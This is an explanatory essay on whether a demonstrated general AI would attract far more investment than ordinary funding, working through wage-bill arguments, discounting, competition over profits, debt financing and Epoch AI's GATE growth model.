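# Would a demonstrated general AI system unlock far more capital than ordinary investment can?

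## The argument, and how large investments are paid for

Companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models in data centres, buildings full of specialised chips. They must pay for the chips, buildings and electricity before most of the revenue comes in. How fast AI develops therefore depends partly on how much money investors will provide and what evidence they need first.

Some writers on the economics of AI expect investors to supply far more money once a *general AI* has been shown to work. A general AI is a system that can do most of the mental work people do for pay, at least as well as they do it. Employers worldwide pay workers about $50 trillion a year, the world's *wage bill*. A system that could replace even part of that labour might earn its owners trillions of dollars a year, so investors who were convinced that it worked should be willing to supply trillions a year to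 build more of it.

A related term, *transformative AI*, is defined by the AI's effects. Following Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, defines it as AI that brings a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, in much less time. An AI can be general without being transformative. If regulators kept a general AI out of most workplaces, its effects and its investors' returns would both be rather small.

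### The chain of reasoning

The case for a flood of capital has four steps:

1. Somebody shows that an AI system can do general work.
2. Investors raise their estimate of what the system is worth.
3. Buyers pay for the system in place of labour.
4. The revenue, and the expectation of more, pays for more computing capacity and better systems.

The fourth step leads back to the first, so the chain is a loop. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* summarize the loop: better AI automates more tasks, which has more economic impact, which draws more investment, which produces better AI.

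The fullest early version of the argument is in Davidson (2023), *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, written for Open Philanthropy. Davidson believed that systems well short of general AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, while investment in AI software and hardware was then in the tens of billions. Davidson therefore expected investment to speed up once the relevant people "wake up" to the gap, either because AI companies reinvest their revenue or because impressive demonstrations attract outside money. Davidson modelled neither route in detail, and instead assumed that people wake up when AI could readily automate 6% of mental tasks, weighted by their economic value. "Readily" means that firms would find the automation profitable and could complete it within a year if they gave it priority. Davidson put world output at about $100 trillion,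 with half going to labour, so 6% corresponds to roughly $3 trillion of work a year.

In the model, spending then rises over years rather than all at once, because chip factories take years to build even if every investor sees the opportunity. World spending on computing power doubles about every three years, a guess based on the growth of chip sales, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the expansion of munitions production in wartime. Spending on hardware research grows by about 17% a year, up from 4%.

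*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to judge the strength of this loop using *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another, and the strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose that 1% more capability brought 2% more revenue, 1% more revenue brought 0.5% more investment, and 1% more investment brought 0.5% more capability. The product is 0.5, so each trip around the loop would yield half the gain of the one before, and the process would fade unless something else kept it going. If any one elasticity were near zero, the loop would stop however high the others were. One possible weak point is *value capture*, the share of a technology's value that its sellers keep as profit. If several companies sell similar systems and undercut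 one another, buyers get most of the benefit and investors may see little of it.

In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham collects and answers several objections to the inference from what a system can do to what people would pay for it. One is that employers can already hire remote workers cheaply, yet outsourced work is a small part of the economy, so remote labour may not be worth that much. Cunningham used to make this argument but now thinks it confuses quantity with quality, since many people do very well-paid jobs over the internet.

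Another objection is that businesses adopt new technology slowly. Cunningham replies that if potential output doubles every year, it is 32 times its starting level after five years, and closing just 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output in a year would more than double actual output. But this assumes machines that can do everything any human can do, including physical work, in numbers that double yearly, which is a demanding premise. A system that did most office work would give buyers more reason to wait, and rapid growth in output would not determine how much of the money reached the people who financed it.

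### Two claims that are easy to confuse

People who discuss AI financing often treat two claims as one. The first is that the *prospect* of general AI attracts capital. The second is that a *demonstration* of general AI would release a further, much larger amount. A demonstration here means public evidence strong enough that most investors and buyers accept that a system is a general AI.

Today's large investments support only the claim about the prospect of general AI, and only partly, because a company that buys chips to meet demand for its current products needs no opinion about general AI. The claim about demonstration concerns how much more money would come after proof than would have come without it. Capital expenditure (spending on long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips) at the five largest American spenders was set to roughly double in 2026, far faster than the three-year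 doubling in Davidson's model, even though nobody had produced a demonstration that most investors accepted. This could mean that much more would follow proof, or that current spending already reflects much of what investors would learn from it.

Investors compare future money with present money using a *discount rate*, the yearly return they require. At a discount rate of *r*, a payment of *X* due in *n* years has a *present value* of *X* / (1 + *r*)ⁿ. Suppose investors in a general AI would receive one payment of $100 billion in ten years, and they require 8% a year. Since 1.08 to the tenth power is about 2.16, the payment is worth about $46 billion today. If they paid more than that, they would earn less than the 8% they require.

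A convincing demonstration adds less value the more likely investors already think the system is to work. Suppose they give it one chance in four. The prospect is then worth about $12 billion to them, and the demonstration multiplies its value by four. If they instead give it three chances in four, the prospect is already worth about $35 billion, and the demonstration adds only a third.

The discount rate can also change. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) models an economy exposed to sudden jumps in AI productivity. Firms in the model invest more when a jump becomes more likely, and more again when it arrives. The uncertainty also adds about 3 percentage points to the extra return investors require for holding shares. In the example, raising the discount rate from 8% to 11% cuts the value of the certain payment from $46 billion to $35 billion.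 That would cancel almost all of the gain for investors who had initially given the payment a three in four chance.

### What could count as a demonstration

A test result is the most obvious candidate for a demonstration, and a scientific achievement is the most impressive, but both show ability only in a narrow field. Employers pay for work as varied as preparing tax returns and booking hotels. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities from broad ones. A system could get steadily better at optimising AI research benchmarks without improving at the wider range of tasks that employers pay for.

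Brynjolfsson and his co-authors list markers that other people have proposed, including an AI able to do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs, a "drop-in" remote worker, and economic growth of 30% a year. The task-based markers are awkward because the set of human tasks keeps changing. Machines have probably taken over more than 80% of the work people did in 1800, and nobody regards that as the arrival of general AI. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not expect any single indicator to give a sharp boundary.

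Revenue is better evidence because buyers have spent their own money, but it comes late. If investors wait for trillions in sales before they supply trillions in capital, the result looks like the ordinary growth of a successful industry. A demonstration can unlock money that ordinary investment could not only if it persuades investors before those sales happen.

A contract can also define the moment general AI is achieved, and Microsoft and OpenAI tried for years to write one that did. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, the industry's usual name for general AI. OpenAI's 2018 charter described AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a definition that would be hard to settle in court. Willison (2026) traces the later changes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased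 OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. A 2023 agreement, reported in the press in 2024, tied AGI to systems that could generate about $100 billion in total profits, the most that OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to. In October 2025 the companies added an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* said that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean the clause is dead. Both companies were well informed and had strong reasons to find a workable test for AGI, but they gave up on having one.

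A deal between OpenAI and Amazon may have come closer to making money conditional on proof. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, with $15 billion up front and $35 billion to follow "when certain conditions are met". The Information's *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* raised the possibility that the conditions included a declaration of AGI, alongside an IPO (initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public). GeekWire found in regulatory filings that two events would force Amazon to pay: an IPO, and a milestone whose definition the companies had blacked out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that the company was not making new deals that stop when it reaches AGI. Strictly speaking, that does not rule out a deal in which reaching AGI triggers a payment.

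By 31 July 2026 Amazon had paid the full amount. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon gave no reason for the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. The contract also let Amazon buy the remaining shares at any time, so the payment is not evidence that OpenAI reached the undisclosed milestone.

There may never be a single moment when general AI is demonstrated. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but is still very steep. Davidson's median estimate was that it would take three years to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of mental tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with a 10% chance of it taking less than about four months and a 10% chance of it taking more than 20 years. If progress were continuous in this way, investors would revise their estimates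 with each release. The extra investment might be just as large in total, but it would arrive in stages and be hard to distinguish from investment that would have happened anyway.

### Where the money comes from

Convinced investors still need money to invest, and each source of it has a limit. The cheapest source for an established company is its *operating cash flow*, the cash its operations generate before it pays for new assets. No outsider has to approve the spending, but this source cannot fund more than the existing business brings in. The largest technology companies are reaching that limit. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* (2026) describes their capital expenditure as on course to overtake operating cash flow.

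Young companies have little cash flow, so they raise money by selling shares, at first to venture capital funds. These funds collect fixed pools of money from pension funds, universities and wealthy families and spread it over many risky firms, so no single firm can get more than a small part of a fund. Larger share sales draw on companies, sovereign funds and eventually the public, and are limited by the price these investors will pay. OpenAI's funding round of February 2026 raised $110 billion, all of it from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. The new investors got about 13% of the company. At half the valuation, the existing owners would have had to give up about 23% to raise the same sum.

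Bonds and bank loans let companies raise money without giving up ownership. In *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) expected the size of AI investment to make firms rely less on cash flow and more on debt, and this has happened. The biggest technology companies issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. According to Chicago Booth, they issued more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

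Shareholders' gains have no limit if general AI turns out to be worth trillions. Lenders, however, receive only the agreed interest, so they care mainly about the chance of not being repaid. A demonstration should therefore attract share buyers much more than lenders, unless it also makes default less likely. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees have already noticed a gap of this kind, with share prices far ahead of what debt markets implied. AI companies also face competition for loans. The Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, expects clean technology and defence to borrow heavily in the same years, interest.co.nz reports.

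*Private credit*, meaning loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks or the bond market, has become the flexible part of the financing. A developer or a specially created company borrows to build a data centre, and the technology company rents it. Columbia Business School points out that this lets the build-out grow much faster than the technology companies' own balance sheets would permit. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* calls these arrangements "shadow borrowing", because they work much like debt but stay largely off the companies' accounts. Time is one limit on this borrowing, because chips age quickly. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) warns that a data centre's useful life may turn out to be shorter than the loan that paid for it. It compares data centres to the fibre-optic cables of the early 2000s, which eventually proved useful, but often too late for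 the people who had financed them.

Much of this lending depends on *compute commitments*, contracts in which AI companies promise to pay for computing capacity in future years. Chicago Booth's *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* (2026) describes how these promises support company valuations, the valuations support borrowing, and the borrowing pays for more capacity. This is the fourth step of the chain, but based on expected rather than actual revenue. The process can also reverse. If lenders start to doubt the promises, valuations fall and credit shrinks with them.

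Governments are the last source. They can tax and borrow on a scale no company can match, and they do not need to make a profit. Their limit is political, since legislatures must approve the spending and have other uses for the money.

### How large is ordinary investment?

American investment in telecommunications, the last comparable build-out, peaked at about 1.5% of US gross domestic product (GDP) in the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter use that figure as their benchmark and put spending by the five largest AI spenders at 2.4% of GDP for 2026. Their ratio is approximate because it compares the companies' worldwide spending with US GDP alone. Famous government programmes were smaller. Deborah Stine's 2009 report for the US Congressional Research Service found that the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and the Apollo Moon programme each cost about 0.4% of GDP in their most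 expensive year.

A demonstration is supposed to release much larger sums. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has envisaged the industry spending several trillion dollars a year by 2028 or 2029. All private fixed investment in the United States, including houses, factories and software, comes to about $5.5 trillion a year. Investment of $3 trillion a year in AI would equal more than half of that, or nearly a tenth of US GDP, about six times the share that telecommunications reached at its peak.

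## What the world's wage bill could justify

Most arguments for very large AI investment begin by comparing its cost with the world's wage bill. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher who has advised Open Philanthropy, made the comparison in interviews in 2023 and 2024. The research group Epoch AI made it in a 2024 report on how long companies could keep training ever larger models.

### Shulman's version

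In Dwarkesh Patel's 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman put the world economy at $100 trillion a year, with $50 trillion to $70 trillion going to wages. He argued that a general AI would take over that work and then add to it, so the finished system would be "worth throwing our whole economy into", provided it did not lead to disaster.

But companies can't buy the finished system, so Shulman expected them to proceed one training run at a time, weighing the risk of each against the revenue it might add. OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model of the time, had cost perhaps $50 million to $100 million to train. Shulman was sure that companies would spend $1 billion on a run, because the largest had research budgets in the tens of billions and a percentage point of the search market was worth about $1 billion to them. Reaching $100 billion would take several years of those budgets, and larger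 models would have to keep becoming useful for new tasks, such as driving cars or software engineering. A $1 trillion run would need new chip factories.

Shulman thought those factories could pay for themselves. The best software engineers earn millions of dollars a year, and an AI can work about four times as many hours as a person. A future chip running an AI as good as those engineers might bring in close to $10 million a year and cost tens of thousands of dollars to buy.

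The 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, gives a more cautious version of the same calculation. Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip, cost about $30,000, and Shulman judged its raw speed (though not its memory) to be close to a human brain's. Millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour. A chip that did the work of one of them would earn back its price in 300 hours, or less than two weeks of continuous running. Chip makers would have to charge more if they expanded quickly. TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips, had about $70 billion of revenue in 2022 and about $100 billion of plant and equipment, so it would have to more than double its prices to recover that $100 billion from a single year's sales. The chip would still pay for itself in about a month at $75,000. These estimates assume software that uses a chip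 as efficiently as a person uses a brain.

Shulman also described a scenario in which the money could run out, where companies spend $100 billion and find that progress has slowed. The rapid growth until then would have come from moving money, chips and researchers out of other uses. That can happen only once, so afterwards AI budgets could grow only about as fast as the economy.

That risk is greater if partial automation earns little. A self-driving car with ten times a human's accident rate saves the driver's wage but adds more than that in insurance costs. If much of the economy works like this, most of the revenue comes only when AI is close to fully general. A demonstration would then attract a great deal of investment, but investors would first have to finance a long series of disappointing products.

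### Epoch AI's version

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* mainly examined whether supplies of electricity, chips and data would allow a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of the decade, and concluded that they probably would. The chips for such a run would cost about $200 billion, or half as much if training took six months instead of three.

Epoch AI put worldwide pay at about $60 trillion a year and thought that capturing even a fraction of it would justify investing trillions. It argued only briefly that investors would provide the money, and did not attempt a full analysis of their decisions. Evidence well short of a demonstration of general AI might persuade investors earlier, such as a new model that earned more than $20 billion in its first year, or AI that could work independently in the background on a computer. Epoch AI's 2025 follow-up, *AI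 in 2030*, still lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why growth might depart from its trend.

An appendix to the 2024 report approaches the question from the side of society. Suppose that people's consumption stays constant until AI automates the economy, and is unlimited afterwards. How much would they give up each year to have automation in 20 years instead of 30? Epoch AI assumed that each year of waiting costs people an amount proportional to 1/*c*, where *c* is their consumption, and that they care 2% less about each later year. They are then indifferent between the two dates when

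*c*₁ / *c*₂ = (1 − 0.98²¹) / (1 − 0.98³¹) ≈ 0.74

where *c*₁ is consumption with the earlier date and *c*₂ with the later one. So it would be worth giving up 26% of consumption every year. Americans consume about $18.75 trillion a year, and Epoch AI put the justified sacrifice at around $4.7 trillion of it (26% is in fact nearer $4.9 trillion).

These assumptions are aggressive, as Epoch AI acknowledged. One is that the sacrifice is certain to work. If it had only a 30% chance of bringing automation forward, the same formula would justify giving up about 8% of consumption, or $1.4 trillion a year. The bigger difficulty for financing is that the benefit goes to all consumers, while investors need enough of it to come back to them as profit. Epoch AI later built a full economic model of the problem, in which the optimal investment was $25 trillion.

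### The calculation as a formula

Neither Shulman nor Epoch AI wrote the investor's side of the argument as a single formula, but it comes down to a few quantities:

*V* = (*W* × *s* × *p* × *m* × *q*) / (*r* × (1 + *r*)ⁿ)

*V* is the amount investors could justify investing today. The table defines the other letters and works through three cases. The inputs are assumptions chosen to show how the arithmetic behaves, not forecasts.

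| | Before a demonstration | After a demonstration | After a demonstration, with strong competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage bill, *W* | $50 trillion a year | $50 trillion a year | $50 trillion a year |
| Share automated, *s* | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Price as a fraction of the wage, *p* | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Profit margin, *m* | 40% | 40% | 5% |
| Probability of success, *q* | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Discount rate, *r* | 15% | 15% | 15% |
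| Wait in years, *n* | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| **Justified investment, *V*** | **$1.1 trillion** | **$4.5 trillion** | **under $0.6 trillion** |

In the first case, AI does work that used to cost $5 trillion a year in wages. Buyers pay half of that, $2.5 trillion, and the sellers keep $1 trillion after running costs. With a 30% chance of success, the expected profit is $300 billion a year. If that profit continues indefinitely, dividing it by the discount rate gives a value of $2 trillion, which the four-year wait reduces to $1.1 trillion.

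The $1.1 trillion is a total rather than a yearly budget. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, which is roughly $440 billion a year. At that rate, $1.1 trillion would last about two and a half years.

The demonstration roughly quadruples the sum investors could justify. The higher probability triples it, while the shorter wait multiplies it by only 1.3. The margin matters at least as much as the probability, because if the demonstration attracted enough rivals to cut the margin from 40% to 10%, investors could justify no more than before.

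The result is also sensitive to *r* and to how long the profits last. Investors often require a high return because a project may fail, so setting *r* at 15% as well as assuming a 30% chance of success may count some of the risk twice. With *r* at 8%, the first case justifies $2.8 trillion. But profits rarely last for ever, and if competition removed the sellers' profit after only three years, the first case would justify about $0.4 trillion.

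Multiplying the quantities together also wrongly treats them as independent. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), a monopoly seller's markup reduces how much human work AI displaces, because more expensive AI is a worse substitute. A seller therefore cannot assume both a high price and a high share of automation. In the same model, wages fall for the workers AI can replace and rise for the others, and the total wage bill goes up. AI revenue does not have to come out of the existing $50 trillion, even though the formula starts with that figure.

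### Wages when labour is no longer scarce

Today's wages reflect how hard it is to find another person who can do the work. A technology that made such work plentiful would lower its price, and the whole calculation depends on that price.

Shulman's own chip example shows how far the price of AI work could fall. Suppose a $30,000 chip runs continuously for four years, drawing 1.7 kilowatts (Epoch AI's estimate, including cooling and supporting equipment) at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip and its electricity then cost a little over $1 an hour. If one chip could do work that now costs $100 an hour, competition could push the price from half the wage towards 1% of it. Revenue from work now worth $5 trillion a year would drop from $2.5 trillion a year to about $50 billion, unless buyers wanted much more of it. Shulman accepts that prices would fall like this. In the 2024 interview, he expects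 AI to make mental work millions of times more abundant and energy only hundreds or thousands of times, so an hour of a lawyer's time must become vastly cheaper relative to a piece of toast.

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't Be Missed*, works out where wages would settle. In Restrepo's model, people or computers can do any kind of work, and the amount done is

*X* = *L* + *Q* / *α*

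where *L* is human labour, *Q* is the computing devoted to the task, and *α* is the computing needed to match one unit of human work. General AI means that *α* is finite for every task. The total supply of computing then grows without limit. Eventually computers do at least part of all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy or moving goods. From then on, a worker is worth the computing that an employer saves by hiring them, so the wage is at most *α* times the value of a unit of computing. Output keeps growing with the supply of computing while wages do not, and labour's share of GDP falls towards zero.

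Even so, Restrepo proves that total wages end up higher than they were before general AI, though some workers may earn less. If 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI, they could produce what they used to. In an efficient economy that move could not raise total output, so those workers must already have been producing at least as much where they were. The argument fails if people and AI compete for something in fixed supply, such as land.

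For investors, the route to that end point matters more than the end point itself. Restrepo finds that if computing is the constraint during the transition, its value starts high and declines gradually. Early owners could then charge close to human wages for a while. Shulman's figures suggest that the scarcity could last some time, because a year's output of 10 million brain-equivalent chips, each working four times a person's hours, would add the equivalent of about 1% of the world's workforce. If computing is plentiful and AI's abilities are the constraint, wages can drop suddenly whenever AI masters a task, and sellers get no such period of high prices.

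In the long run of Restrepo's model, nearly all income goes to the owners of computing. But the model takes the growth of computing as given and leaves out what it costs to build, so computing could earn a large share of income and still yield a poor return on the money invested in it.

### How much of the work AI could reach

The share automated, *s*, depends partly on physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes Restrepo's assumptions to reflect an old observation in robotics, that moving around and handling objects are harder for computers than mathematics. If some essential physical task can never be automated, and physical and mental work each contribute a fixed share of output, physical workers keep their share of income no matter how much computing power is available.

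In Bara's numerical example, mental and physical work have equal shares, and matching an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as matching an hour of mental work. AI takes over the mental work after about 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92. Between those dates, labour receives half of all income. The dates are not reliable forecasts, because the example has only about half a million full-time workers and computing grows by just 22% a year. The division of income is more informative. Investors would be limited to the mental half of the economy, but that half would grow, because output in the example rises by roughly 10% a year even while people do all the physical work.

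Shulman has two replies to the objection about physical work. First, until there are enough robots, people can do physical tasks under the direction of AI systems that see and hear through the workers' phones, so a modestly skilled worker could do an expert's job. Second, industrial robots already cost only $50,000 to $100,000. With good enough control software, one robot could replace several factory workers, and Shulman expects large-scale production and better technology to cut the payback time to well under a year. That payback time is a forecast about robotics, whereas the argument about chips depends only on better software.

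Counting tasks can also mislead when all the work is mental. In an interview with Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell gives an example from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI. Mishkin had to email Trammell and then discuss the email with him on a call. An AI might have written the email faster, but Mishkin would then have had to study its wording before the call, so it was quicker to write it herself. Someone counting tasks would say AI could do half the job, but using it would have saved no time.

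If many jobs are like this, automation brings in little revenue until AI can do the whole job, and then brings in a lot at once. This supports the claim that a demonstration would matter, because revenue from partial automation would be a poor guide to what a general system could earn. It also means that an *s* of 10% is not simply a tenth of the way to general AI.

### Who keeps the profit

Even if AI did 10% of the world's paid work at half the wage, its sellers might make very little profit. Trammell says that AI developers have "so little moat", or lasting protection against competitors. A company spends heavily on a better model, another company soon produces one that is better still, and customers switch. In one family of growth models, innovators invest only if they expect a temporary monopoly, through a patent or a trade secret, that lasts long enough to repay them. Faster progress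 shortens these monopolies, and investors who foresee this will provide less money from the start.

A demonstration could make the problem worse, because rivals as well as investors would learn that the goal is reachable and roughly how to reach it. The last column of the table uses an assumed margin of 5%, which is low for software but normal for a business that sells nearly the same product as its competitors to customers who can leave at any time.

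One reply is that the profit may move to chip makers instead of disappearing. If many companies can build a general AI but chips are scarce, chip makers can raise their prices and collect much of the profit that the AI companies lose. Shulman noted in 2024 that AI chips already sold at enormous markups because demand exceeded supply. High chip prices would also attract investment in new chip factories, the slowest part of the expansion. But an investor in an AI company would benefit only if the company owned chips or had secured them cheaply in advance.

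Competition does not reduce the benefit to society. Epoch AI's estimate of how much consumption people would sacrifice for earlier automation does not depend on who receives the profit. In principle, a government could justify spending that no private investor could, though it would have to persuade taxpayers to give up something now for a gain that might be decades away.

### Output that no workforce could have supplied

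The best reply to all these objections is that the wage bill is the wrong ceiling. It measures the work people do at today's prices, and cheap AI would make it worth doing things that nobody now pays for. Shulman's example is a superb tutor and carer for every child at all hours. Most parents could not afford to hire people to do this, because each child would need a team working in shifts.

Trammell makes a related point about new products. In an economy whose only good is horses, people may be worse off than a middle-class American today however many horses they own, because no number of horses makes up for goods that haven't been invented yet. The value of new goods could therefore exceed any estimate based on existing work.

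Whether sellers could earn revenue from all this depends on how demand responds. Shulman estimates that doubling the world's computing power has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by only about 15%, because computers could do only a small part of what the economy needs. As AI learns to do everything people do, Shulman expects each doubling of computing power to at least double revenue. If companies supplied 50 times as much computing, their revenue would slightly more than double at the historical rate, but would rise at least 50-fold at the rate Shulman expects.

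Food is a warning to investors in AI, because farming once made up most of the economy and shrank to a small part of it by becoming so productive. Trammell describes a common life cycle in which a new good takes a small share of spending at first, a larger share as it gets cheaper and people buy much more of it, and a small share again once they have enough. Economists often use the same pattern to argue that growth will slow, because spending shifts towards whatever AI cannot improve. Shulman answers that people became hundreds of times richer while farming shrank, and that a sector which starts at 1% of the economy can come to dominate it only after everything else has become extraordinarily abundant. This is a good defence of rapid growth, but it is less reassuring for investors, since AI services, like food, could become both indispensable and cheap.

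Very high returns would at least attract savings. Shulman observes that many people will not postpone spending for a real return of 2% a year, but a great many would for 100%. The same investment opportunities would also raise the discount rate. If it doubled to 30% in the table's second case, the justified investment would fall from $4.5 trillion to about $1.8 trillion.

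## The economic model that recommends investing $25 trillion

The formula in the previous section takes as given how much of the world's work AI can do and how long investors must wait for it. Both depend partly on how much people invest. *GATE* (2025), a paper by Epoch AI, describes a model of the world economy that calculates investment and automation together. (The name stands for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, where *endogenous* means determined by the model.) With its default settings, the model calculates that the best amount for the world to invest in AI in 2025 is $25 trillion.

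### From investment to output and back

The model starts with a world economy that produces $110 trillion a year. Each year an imaginary *social planner* divides that output between consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, computer chips, and research into better chips and AI software. Chips and research increase computing power, which lets AI do more tasks. AI labour raises output, so the planner has more to divide the following year.

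Let *Q* be the world's stock of computing power and *H* the amount of computing power that a dollar buys. Then

change in *Q* over a year = *I* × *H* − 0.3 × *Q*

where *I* is the value of the new chips at normal prices, and 0.3 reflects the 30% of existing chips that wear out each year. Multiplying *Q* by the efficiency of the software gives *effective compute*, since better software gets more out of the same chips.

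Buying chips in a hurry is expensive. If the planner adds a fraction *x* of the existing stock in a year, a dollar's worth of chips costs

((1 + 2*x*)⁴ − 1) / 8*x*

dollars. Adding half the stock costs nearly four times the normal price, and doubling it costs ten times the normal price. A planner who had been adding half the stock each year could spend 100 times as much and get only about five times as many chips.

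The planner uses some of the effective compute to train AI systems and the rest to run them. At the start, AI can do 10% of all tasks. Once training passes a threshold, each tenfold increase in effective training compute adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do every task at about 3 × 10³⁶ operations. That is about 60 billion times the largest training run at the start of the simulation, though better software counts towards the total. This requirement is a guess, and users of the model can set it thousands of times higher or lower. The computing power left for running AI determines how many "digital workers" the planner can put on each task, and the hardest tasks need a billion times as much computing power as the easiest.

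Output, *Y*, is then

*Y* = *A* × *E*^0.65 × *K*^0.35

where *K* is ordinary capital, *A* is a constant for general productivity, and *E* is the effective amount of labour, by people and AI together:

*E* = (average of *w*^*ρ* over all tasks)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *w* is the amount of work done on a task. The parameter *ρ* (rho) is always negative and controls how far unautomated tasks hold back the rest. Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for a fraction *f* of tasks while people carry on with the others as before. Effective labour is then multiplied by (1 − *f*)^(1/*ρ*), which gives these results:

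| Share of tasks with unlimited AI labour | *ρ* = −0.5 | *ρ* = −0.65 (default) | *ρ* = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 2.25 times | 1.9 times | 1.08 times |
| Two thirds | 9 times | 5.4 times | 1.25 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 35 times | 1.6 times |

With *ρ* at its default of −0.65, even infinite labour on a third of tasks doesn't quite double effective labour. At −5, the lowest value the model accepts, automating 90% of tasks raises effective labour less than automating a third does at the default. Epoch AI chose −0.65 as a rough midpoint of published estimates for whole economies, but those estimates are weak evidence of how well one particular task can substitute for another.

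Finally, the planner chooses the path that gives the highest total, over all future years, of

(*c*^(1−*η*) − 1) / (1 − *η*)

where *c* is consumption per person and each year counts about 5% less than the one before. The default value of *η* (eta) is 1.45, so an extra dollar is worth only a little over a third as much to someone who is twice as rich. No simple formula gives the answer. A computer starts with a guess for every year's choices and keeps adjusting them until the total stops improving.

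### A quarter of world output

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports the model's main results. The $25 trillion is about 24% of the world's annual output and 50 times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data-centre project. In the model, world output grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects 2.6%. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the article that launched the model, had given an investment figure of nearly $20 trillion a year and described it as unrealistic.

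The planner spends this money before AI produces much value. Automating the world's $50 trillion of paid work is worth so much that doing it even a few years sooner justifies paying several times the normal price for chips. Growth also passes 20% a year when AI can do only about 30% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho were surprised that the unautomated tasks didn't hold growth back more.

Epoch AI also built optional additions that make the planner more cautious. One makes the planner underestimate the benefits of research by a factor of ten, to represent *spillovers*, the benefits that go to competitors and the public instead of the company that paid for the research. Another makes the planner unsure how far automation can go, with a 50% chance that AI never automates more than 30% of tasks. Adding spillovers alone barely changes investment in 2025, but adding both lowers it to about 15% of gross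 world product.

The weak effect of spillovers offers investors limited reassurance, because the adjustment applies only to research and leaves the return on chips unchanged. If competition between companies pushed the price of AI labour down towards its cost, chip owners would also lose most of their profit. This version of the model does not include that effect.

### Where the money would come from

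The *GATE* paper puts world saving at about 27% of output, which is about $32 trillion on the IMF's estimate of $118 trillion for world output in 2025. Investing $25 trillion would take nearly four-fifths of what the world's households, companies and governments save. Even the cautious version, at 15% of output, would take more than half.

Most of this saving already goes to replacing things that wear out. The model has $450 trillion of ordinary capital, which loses 6.5% of its value a year, or about $29 trillion. If the planner took $25 trillion of the $32 trillion, the remaining $7 trillion would cover less than a quarter of the wear, and the stock of houses, roads, factories and power lines would shrink by about 5% in the first year. By the model's output equation, that would reduce output by less than 2%, which is small compared with the 23% growth the planner expects. Epoch AI does find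 that the planner moves resources out of ordinary capital and into computing. To leave other investment alone, the planner would have to cut the world's consumption by 29%.

A planner can order this, but AI companies would have to outbid everyone else who wants to borrow. Krugman (2026) explains in *AI Versus Everything Else* that when an economy is close to full employment, businesses are already using all the credit available at the current interest rate, so a large new borrower has to offer more. Rates rise and other investment falls, which economists call *crowding out*. Krugman argues that data centres are already crowding out investment in the rest of the American economy.

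Interest rates would also rise for a second reason, which is that people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save. GATE doesn't calculate interest rates, but in a standard economy with the same preferences the real interest rate (after subtracting expected inflation) is

*r* = 5% + 1.45 × *g*

where *g* is the growth of consumption per person. If consumption grows at 2% a year, the rate is about 8%. At 20% growth, it is 34%. The payment of $100 billion in ten years from the first section, worth $46 billion at 8%, would then be worth only about $5 billion. An AI investment would have to pay back very fast to be attractive, and a 30-year mortgage or a new railway would be out of the question.

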